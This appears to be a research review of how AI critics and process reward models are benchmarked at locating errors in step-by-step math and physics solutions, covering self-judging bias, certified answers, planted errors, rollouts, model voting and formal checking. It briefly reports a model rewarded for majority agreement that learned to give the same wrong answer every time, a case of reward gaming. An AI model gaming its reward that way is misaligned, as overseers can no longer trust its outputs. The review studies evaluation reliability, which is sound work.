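The three models that wrote Hard2Verify's solutions also judged them step by step. All three caught errors most easily in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models. A critic tested only on weak models' solutions will therefore probably look better than it would if tested on a strong model's.

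Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions. It may be worse at spotting its own mistakes, or those mistakes may simply be subtle, since GPT-5 also found them the hardest to catch. The evidence that Gemini is lenient towards its own correct work is stronger. It approved 92.9% of the correct steps it had written, but only 85.1% of those GPT-5 had written.

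Yeadon and colleagues found no consistent favouritism in physics. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged some of its own solutions, and Fable 5 judged some by Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the same company. The share of errors they flagged in these solutions was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than in others, by 7 to 12 percentage points. The samples were so small that the study could have missed a difference of less than about 20 points.

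A model that checks its own work can also make it worse by rejecting right answers. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* tested eight open models that judged their own solutions, looked for the first error and rewrote from there. They flagged 68.3% of their wrong answers but also a third of their right ones. After several rounds, they had changed 10.9% of the right answers to wrong ones and fixed 6.2% of the wrong ones. Requiring nine verdicts to agree before any rewrite reduced the share of right answers made wrong to 6.0%, but the models then fixed only 3.5% of the wrong ones.

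For each solution, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps a model had written correctly with the share it later judged correctly. The second was nearly always higher, which they take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But the result shows only that the models catch some of their errors without raising too many false alarms, because a critic that approved every step would judge as many steps correctly as the model had written correctly.

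### What happens when the critic knows the answer

Benchmarks of worked solutions usually have a reference answer, and it is tempting to give it to the critic. Yeadon and colleagues tested what this does, using their 237 physics solutions and eight critics. With no answer to go on, the critics differed greatly at detection:

| Critic | Erroneous solutions flagged | Clean solutions passed | Balanced accuracy |
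|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 7.8% | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.6% | 38.0% | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.3% | 73.6% | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.8% | 54.3% | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 83.7% | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 89.9% | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 82.2% | 0.795 |
| Fable 5 | 72.6% | 96.1% | 0.844 |

Kimi K3 ran with little reasoning to save money, so its row understates what it can do.

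The team then gave the critics the answer in three ways. In the first, they described it in the prompt as an unverified suggestion. In the second, they told the critic in the prompt that the answer was correct, but that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. In the third, the critic gave its verdict without the answer, then was shown the answer, certified as correct, and could revise its verdict.

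| What the critic saw | Balanced accuracy, detection | First errors located exactly |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0.637 | 26.1% |
| Unverified answer | 0.712 | 29.1% |
| Certified answer | 0.796 | 37.9% |
| Certified answer, after a first verdict | 0.783 | 41.8% |

Detection improved a great deal, but even with a certified answer the critics located fewer than two in five errors. The improvement came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. Among the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a hidden error, the share flagged fell by 8 points, with an interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3. That sample is too small to establish that the share fell, but there is no sign that it rose.

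A critic that is given the certified answer can catch solutions with wrong answers just by comparing the two answers. Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2% of these solutions this way, nearly matching Fable 5 at 98.8%, although its performance without the certified answer was close to guessing. When the answers match, the comparison can't detect hidden errors.

### Certifying the wrong answer

These results compare different solutions, and those with wrong answers may have had more obvious errors. In a second experiment with seven of the critics, Yeadon and colleagues therefore kept each solution the same and changed only the answer they certified.

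The team gave the critics 82 solutions with wrong final answers and told them those answers were correct. The critics flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points fewer than when they were given no answer. The drop also affected stronger critics such as Fable 5, which flagged 83% of the solutions when given no answer but only 19% when told the wrong answer was correct.

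The false certificate often led critics to abandon correct diagnoses. In 177 cases, a critic had correctly identified the first wrong step without seeing the answer. The same critics passed the solution in 98 of those cases when given the false answer, compared with 2 when given the true one.

In the reverse experiment, the team took 50 clean solutions and, for each, certified as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The critics' flag rate on these solutions was 58 percentage points higher than when they had the true answer. In 165 of the 199 new flags (82.9%), they blamed a step in the middle of the working, where the labels mark no error, rather than just reporting that the conclusions differed.

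Some of this reliance is reasonable. Of the 237 solutions, 45% contain an error, but only 16% of those with a correct answer do. A critic that relies on the certificate should therefore be less ready to report an error when the answers match. It still shouldn't invent a faulty step or drop a correct objection to a real one. Certificates can also be false by accident, because some published reference answers are wrong.

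### Designing a benchmark around this

Yeadon and colleagues recommend testing critics without giving them the answer, reporting localization alongside detection, and separating solutions whose conclusion reveals an error from those whose conclusion doesn't. They also suggest a simple check: swap the certified answer and see whether the critic's verdict on the unchanged solution flips. If it does, the score partly measures the critic's trust in the answer.

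ProcessBench and Hard2Verify don't show critics the correct answer, but a critic can still solve an easy problem itself and compare its answer with the solution's. Of the 2,221 erroneous solutions in ProcessBench, 1,700 have a wrong final answer and 521 have a correct one. Each entry records whether the final answer is right, so researchers could publish *a*, the accuracy on erroneous solutions, separately for the two groups. A critic that did well only on the 1,700 would probably be relying on the final answer to detect errors.

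Evaluators should withhold the answer when they are measuring how well a critic reads an argument. Someone who has a trustworthy answer and wants to catch as many bad solutions as possible should still use the answer. The critics that located errors best in the study had committed to a verdict first, which suggests revealing the answer only after the critic gives its verdict.

### A reference solution, and a corrected one

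A full reference solution gives a critic more information than a final answer because it also shows the correct steps. Srivatsa and colleagues tested six models on 1,002 faulty student solutions to grade-school problems and 2,077 faulty model-written solutions from PRM800K. Every solution had an error and the prompt asked for the first one, so the critics only had to locate it. The table shows how often five of the six models named the right step when given the problem alone, the reference solution, or a corrected version of the faulty solution.

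| Model | Grade school: alone | Grade school: reference | Grade school: corrected | PRM800K: alone | PRM800K: reference | PRM800K: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 18.3% | – | – | 9.5% | – | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% | 19.6% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
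| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

The reference solution helped most models, but they still missed over a third of the errors in grade-school problems and more than half of the others. One difficulty is that the student may solve the problem differently from the reference. In a problem about kitchens on a space station, the reference has three steps, while the student takes six and introduces an unknown *x*. The critic can't find the error by comparing the two solutions step by step and stopping at the first difference.

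To get around this, the team had each model first use the reference solution to correct the student's solution with as few changes as possible. The model then looked for the first error again, with the corrected version for comparison. The error is where the two versions first differ. In the space-station problem, the corrected version keeps the student's figure for the kitchens in each cylindrical section and adds the total for the whole station, which the student had left out.

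This helped Llama 3 70B most, while LearnLM, which Google trained for teaching, gained almost nothing. Qwen2.5-Math-72B got worse because its rewrites often left the error in place. People who checked a sample found about 70% of Qwen's corrections accurate, compared with over 93% for most of the other models.

The models in this test date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help. The method requires a reference solution, so it can't help with a problem nobody has solved. It also changes what the score measures, since much of the task becomes spotting differences between two similar texts.

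### Does better localization mean better selection?

Many developers want a critic for *best-of-N selection*, in which a model writes *N* solutions to a problem and the critic picks one. The critic is scored by how often the solution it picks has the right answer. Zheng and colleagues object to using this score as the main test of a process reward model because it shows little about how the reward model judges individual steps and depends heavily on which model wrote the solutions. If all *N* answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every critic gets the same result on that problem.

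Selection is in some ways easier than localization. The critic only needs to rank a good solution above a bad one, so it doesn't matter if it picks the wrong step in the bad one as the first error. Selection also doesn't use a threshold, so a process reward model with a badly chosen threshold can score poorly at localization and still rank solutions well.

Finding the first error exactly can make it harder to choose a correct answer. Among ProcessBench's Omni-MATH solutions with a correct final answer, more than half contain an error, and a perfect first-error critic would reject all of those. This does no harm if another candidate solution has no errors, but if every candidate has one, the critic can't distinguish a right answer with a small slip from a wrong answer.

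Hard2Verify offers indirect evidence that critics that are good at finding the first error are usually also good at judging whether a whole solution is correct. Pandit and colleagues scored 23 prompted critics on both tasks. When both scores come from the same step-by-step verdicts, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.95. The six process reward models ranked in the same order on both tasks.

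Some of that agreement is automatic, because a critic that names the right step has also judged the solution correctly. The test also compares solutions to many different problems, so a critic could do well by rejecting everything on hard problems and accepting everything on easy ones. That critic would be useless for choosing among several attempts at the same problem. A direct test would have critics with known localization scores choose from the same sets of candidates, written by several different models.

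The exact step matters more when the aim is to repair a solution. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, models rewrote their faulty solutions from where they believed the first error was. They reached the right answer two to four times as often when they restarted at or before the true first error as when they restarted after it and kept the mistake. Three frontier models supplied the "true" locations, so some will be wrong. Solutions whose errors are easy to find may also be easier to fix.

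## What can replace human labels when experts cannot mark the step?

People can label a solution's first error only if they can follow the solution well enough to agree on the step. ProcessBench's annotators struggled with its Olympiad problems, and Zheng and colleagues think some solutions they discarded may have been beyond the annotators' ability. The experts also found no error in a few solutions with wrong final answers, and these came mostly from the two Olympiad-level sources.

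The lack of expert labels becomes a bigger problem as models improve, because critics are most needed for solutions that people can't check. Researchers have tried planting errors in correct solutions, testing whether a model can reach the correct answer from a given step, letting models vote, and using proof-checking software. Much of this work aims to produce training data for process reward models, which can tolerate a fair number of wrong labels, but a benchmark needs more accurate ones.

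### Planting the error

Someone who puts an error into one step of a correct solution already knows where it is. For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues had programmers insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe each one.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) did something similar for mathematics in *PRMBENCH*. They took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to include a particular kind of flaw, such as a contradiction between two steps, a missing condition, or a theorem used where it doesn't apply. They also included some correct alternative solutions to test for false alarms. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels.

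Five volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and judged over 92% of the changes to be correct and reasonable. The remaining changes, up to 8%, may not have produced the intended error, so planted errors also need checking. People scored 83.8 on the benchmark, compared with 68.8 for the best model in the study, Gemini-2-Thinking. The models are now old, so that gap is weak evidence about current critics, but the human score still shows that people often disagree with these labels too. Some disagreement is likely because the benchmark counts redundant steps as flaws, while many annotators would accept them.

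Planting an error also lets researchers control it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), people looked for errors in solutions laid out in up to six formats. Natural errors would have been hard to keep comparable across formats, so the researchers planted one error in each of 42 solutions and checked every solution by hand.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tests a model judge on 720 correct solutions that a program altered, for example by changing a number by one or two or swapping two digits. Two of the four kinds of alteration damage the reasoning but leave the final answer correct. If the judge accepts the original and rejects the altered version, it must have detected the damage. Natural examples of flawed reasoning with a correct answer can be scarce; Yeadon and colleagues found only 24 in 237 physics solutions.

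### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

An edit can leave traces that a natural mistake wouldn't. One of the alterations in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* deletes the last quarter of the reasoning and puts the answer back on a new line, which leaves, in the paper's words, "a visible seam". A critic could find the seam without following the mathematics. When GPT-4o rewrites a step in another model's solution, a change of style might also reveal the error.

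Planted errors also tend to be of the kinds that are easy to plant. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) inserted calculation errors into GPT-4's reasoning and compared them with the model's own mistakes. Of 74 faulty solutions GPT-4 produced unaided, only 7 contained a calculation error that carried through the working, as the planted ones did. Planted and natural errors can differ in position too. In PRMBench the first error comes at about step 8 of 13 on average, while first errors in ProcessBench cluster near the beginning.

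The most direct comparison of planted and natural errors is in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025). The team trained three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by a statement that the step was wrong and then by the correct step. The team then gave the models unfinished solutions that ended in either a planted or a natural error, and counted how often they announced a mistake. The natural errors were made by a version of the same model that had trained only on correct solutions.

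| Model and task | Planted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

For multiplication, Wu and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the planted errors were the wrong kind. For each of 100 natural errors, they generated 10,000 planted ones at the same point, and in at least 95% of cases the planted ones included the exact natural error. They conclude that the context matters. Natural errors appear where the model was already likely to make them, which need not be true of planted ones.

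The natural errors came from a model nearly identical to the one being tested, so the drop may partly reflect the difficulty of noticing mistakes like one's own. It may be smaller for a critic that checks a different model's work. The models were also tiny, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a high score on planted errors will carry over to natural ones.

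Checkers can also rank differently on planted errors than on natural ones. Math-Shepherd's 7B process reward model beats two models from the RLHFlow project on ProcessBench, which uses natural errors, with 31.5 against 28.4 and 26.6. On PRMBench, which uses planted errors, it scores below both, with 47.0 against 54.4 and 54.2. The two benchmarks also use different scoring rules, so planting may not be the only cause.

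Planted errors have had mixed results as training data too. Tang and colleagues had a model insert an error into a correct solution and then critique the result, but found this of limited use.

Planting an error also requires a correct solution to start from. If a proof is too hard for anyone to check, nobody can be sure that the planted error is the first one.

### Finishing the solution many times

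A *rollout* is a continuation of a partial solution. To label a step, a program keeps the solution up to and including that step and has a model finish it several times. The step's score is the share of rollouts that reach the reference answer. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, write it as

*q* = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*a*ᵢ = *a**]

where *n* is the number of rollouts, *a*ᵢ is the answer the *i*-th one reaches and *a** is the reference answer. The bracket counts 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The score can serve as a label directly, or a threshold can turn it into right or wrong. The first step below the threshold would then be the first error.

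This needs no annotators, and anyone with the same model can repeat it. But *q* measures whether a model can still reach the answer, which is different from whether the step is true. Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 20 to 30 are divisible by both 4 and 6. A solution begins:

- Step 1: a number divisible by both 4 and 6 must be divisible by 4 × 6 = 24.

This is false, since 12 is divisible by both. The correct condition is divisibility by 12. But 24 is the only multiple of 12 between 20 and 30, and also the only multiple of 24 in that range, so the answer is 1 either way. If seven of eight rollouts count correctly, *q* is 0.875 and the false step looks sound.

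Something similar happened in one of the physics solutions Yeadon and colleagues collected. The model wrongly concluded that certain vibration modes came in exact pairs, then used a wrong frequency. The two modes it counted were below the question's threshold, so its total was right. Rollouts from the false step would probably have reached the same total. A false step can also score well because later steps in the rollouts correct the mistake.

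The opposite failure is likely on hard problems. If the model can't finish the problem from any starting point, even an excellent first step scores 0. The label then reflects the model's limits, and a stronger model would label the same step differently.

ProcessBench offers some evidence of how well rollout labels work for training. Math-Shepherd's 7B model, which was trained on rollout labels, averaged a balanced F1 of 31.5. A 7B model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels averaged 56.5. The base models also differed (Mistral and Qwen2.5-Math, respectively), so the gap can't be attributed to the labels alone.

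Skywork-PRM-7B allows a closer comparison. It is also based on Qwen2.5-Math, and Kamoi and colleagues list it as trained on rollout labels.

| Process reward model | Labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Rollouts | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Rollouts | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

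Skywork's model scores slightly higher than the one trained on human labels on grade-school problems, but less than half as high on the Olympiad problems. Its training also covered code, and Zheng and colleagues tuned its threshold on the grade-school set, so this comparison is imperfect too. But the pattern fits their explanation that rollout labels are least reliable where models often reach the right answer through faulty steps. This happens much more on hard problems.

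Rollouts also take a lot of compute. At eight per step, a common number, a ten-step solution needs 80 rollouts. They require a reference answer, which rules out most proofs and any problem that nobody has solved.

### Letting models vote

A vote among models requires neither an expert nor an answer. For *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B check each solution 16 times and took the majority verdict on every step. They then trained a 14B process reward model on the results. Its balanced F1 on ProcessBench depended on how they had made the labels:

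| How Qwen3-32B produced the training labels | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| One check, no reference answer | 63.9 |
| Check with the reference answer | 66.4 |
| Majority of 16 checks on each step, no reference answer | 67.5 |

Voting therefore helped about as much as giving the checker the correct answer. The team thinks the answer distracts the checker, which then approves bad steps when the solution's final answer is right and rejects good steps when it is wrong.

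To test the labels, the team marked 788 steps from 75 solutions without seeing the model's verdicts. The majority verdict agreed with them on 89% of the steps, and a single check agreed on 76%. If each check independently had a 24% chance of being wrong on every step, the majority of 16 would be right about 99% of the time. Most of the remaining disagreements must therefore come from steps that the model repeatedly mislabels or from mistakes in the team's own labels, and more votes would not fix either problem.

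This is circular again, because sixteen checks by one model remove its random mistakes but not its consistent ones. A critic that makes the same consistent mistakes will score well on the resulting labels.

First-error labels are also less reliable than the 89% agreement on single steps suggests. The checked solutions average ten or eleven steps, so if the disagreements were spread evenly, only about 30% of solutions would match the team's labels on every step. The true share should be higher, because mistakes probably cluster in a few hard solutions.

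Agreement becomes even less trustworthy when a model is rewarded for it. In a separate test, Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model for giving the same final answer as most of its 16 attempts. At first it improved about as much as a model rewarded for correct answers. After 150 training steps its performance collapsed, because it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Adding people to the vote

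*AudioProcessBench* has Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus independently label every step, and people concentrate on the solutions where the two models disagree. Two people label each of these solutions, with a third if needed, and the team drops the solution if all three differ. Where the models agree completely, the team keeps their labels and spot-checks 200 solutions.

*AudioProcessBench* uses two annotator models from different companies, Google and Alibaba, to reduce the risk that both make the same mistake. This helps, but if both miss an error, the answer key will be wrong unless the spot check happens to include it. Four of the six models that wrote the solutions also come from Google and Alibaba. This could matter, because most of the stronger open critics in the study did worse at judging their own solutions than other models' solutions. If that weakness extends to related models,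 the annotators may have missed some mistakes by models from their own companies.

The best critic on the benchmark is Gemini-3-Flash, which is related to one of the models that labelled the data. It may well deserve first place, but it could also score higher because it makes the same mistakes as that model. Scoring all the critics again on only the solutions that people labelled in full would help test this. If Gemini-3-Flash's lead shrank, shared mistakes would be a likely cause, though the lead could also shrink because those solutions are harder.

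The spot check is less informative than it may seem, because its 95% figure is how often the two people agreed with each other. To judge the quality of the labels, we need to know how often they agreed with the models, which the figure doesn't measure.

In a good spot check, experts would label a random sample without seeing the models' labels, then compare the two sets. If they found no mistakes in the models' labels for 200 solutions, the true error rate would very likely be below 1.5%. They should sample easy and hard solutions separately, since a low average can hide a high error rate on the hard ones. But the result holds only for solutions the experts can judge. Using the models' labels on harder solutions means assuming they are equally good there, and the experts' experience with Olympiad problems suggests that accuracy falls as problems get harder.

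Filtering the models' work more strictly doesn't solve this, because models also end up with too few cases they can confirm. When Tang and colleagues had a model check the corrections in its own critiques, it approved 91.7% of them for problems with one answer and 15.5% for problems with seven answers.

### Checking steps with a program

Formal checking avoids relying on models' judgement, at least for the formal part. A *proof checker* or *solver* is a program that tests whether a statement written in a precise logical language follows from others. Kamoi and colleagues used two such programs, Z3 and Isabelle, to label individual steps.

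Their simplest example has three premises: *A* implies *B*, *B* implies *C*, and *A* is true. A model has to decide whether *C* follows, and it writes:

- Step 1: *A* is true and *A* implies *B*, so *B* is true.
- Step 2: *B* is true and *A* implies *B*, so *C* is true.

For each step, the solver looks for a case in which the step's premises are true and its conclusion is false. It finds none for step 1, so that step is valid. It finds one for step 2, with *B* true and *C* false, so the first-error label is 2. Step 2's conclusion is still correct, because *C* follows from the original premises, but the step cites the wrong premise. Rollouts would probably have given step 2 a perfect score.

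In this way the team labelled 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Small Llama and Qwen models had written the solutions, so the errors are natural, although they are in formal notation. After training on the labels, the models were better at telling right steps from wrong ones in ProcessBench's ordinary prose. The chance that a correct step gets a higher score than a wrong one rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen.

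Formal training may also make a checker too strict. In one problem, *x* had to be a whole number with 3/5 < *x*/7 < 7/9, and the solution rounded the upper limit for *x* from 5.444… to 5.44. The rounding is harmless because *x* is 5 either way. The Llama model scored the step 1.00 without formal training and 0.68 with it.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, combine formal checking with planted errors:

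1. A program builds a correct chain of logical steps from a set of rules, and a prover confirms each one.
2. The program replaces the conclusion of one step with a wrong one, or misuses the rule behind it.
3. For most kinds of error, the prover checks that the new conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. If it does follow, the program rejects the example.
4. The program works out all the later steps again from the wrong result, so the solution continues as if nothing had happened.
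5. The chain is put into ordinary language.

The third stage deals with planted errors that aren't actually wrong, a problem human checkers found in some of PRMBench. The fourth removes signs of where the error was inserted. When tested as critics on 100 of these solutions, Gemini-3.1 found the first error 82.5% of the time, GPT-5 57.5% and GPT-4o 16.0%. Each solution had 7 to 10 steps, so GPT-4o did barely better than picking steps at random.

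Chi and Wang acknowledge that the errors can only be as varied as the templates that produce them. There is also little evidence so far that training on these errors helps a model find natural ones. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 examples raised its average balanced F1 on ProcessBench from 4.1 to 19.2, only a few points above what the best blind guess would score on solutions of that length.

In simple logic, a solver can show that a step doesn't follow by producing a counterexample. In richer mathematics, a proof checker can confirm a valid step, but a step it can't confirm may be false or may just leave out too much detail. A human expert would accept many of these gaps.

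### Who checks the translation?

Most solutions are written in ordinary language, so a program can't check them until they are translated. In *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026), a language model translates each step into a structured record of what the step relies on and whether it calculates something, makes an assumption, draws an inference or states the conclusion. A program then runs the calculations and checks that no step relies on a later one, and a model judges the inferences.

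A model that has seen the solution may misstate the problem to fit it, for instance by leaving out a condition that the solution violates. The system therefore has a model write down the problem's facts and conditions before any model translates the solution.

How much the program can check depends on the subject. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, it handled 80.7% of the checks on calculation steps. On puzzles about family relationships it handled 2.8%, and a model judged the rest. On ProcessBench's grade-school problems, the system accepted 9.7% of the erroneous solutions and rejected 11.4% of the clean ones. Those error rates are respectable for detection but too high for an answer key, and people can label these problems easily.

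The program checks only the translation. In the garden example, step 2 gives the cost of the fence as (12 + 8) × $5 = $100. With a faithful translation, the program computes (12 + 8) × 5, gets 100, and passes the step. It can catch the two missing sides only if the translated problem includes the formula for the perimeter. An unfaithful translation could hide the error completely. If the translator corrected the step to 2 × (12 + 8) × 5 = 200, the program would pass a step that the solution never contained.

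Zhong and colleagues had a model rate how faithful 400 translations were, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.72 when the system's verdict on the solution was correct and 7.55 when it was wrong. The difference is so small that the rating would help little in deciding which verdicts to trust.

A person could judge the translation instead. Comparing one sentence with one formula is much easier than finding the error in a long proof, and the program checks the logic. But the person has to know what the sentence means, so an expert who can't understand a step can't confirm its translation either.
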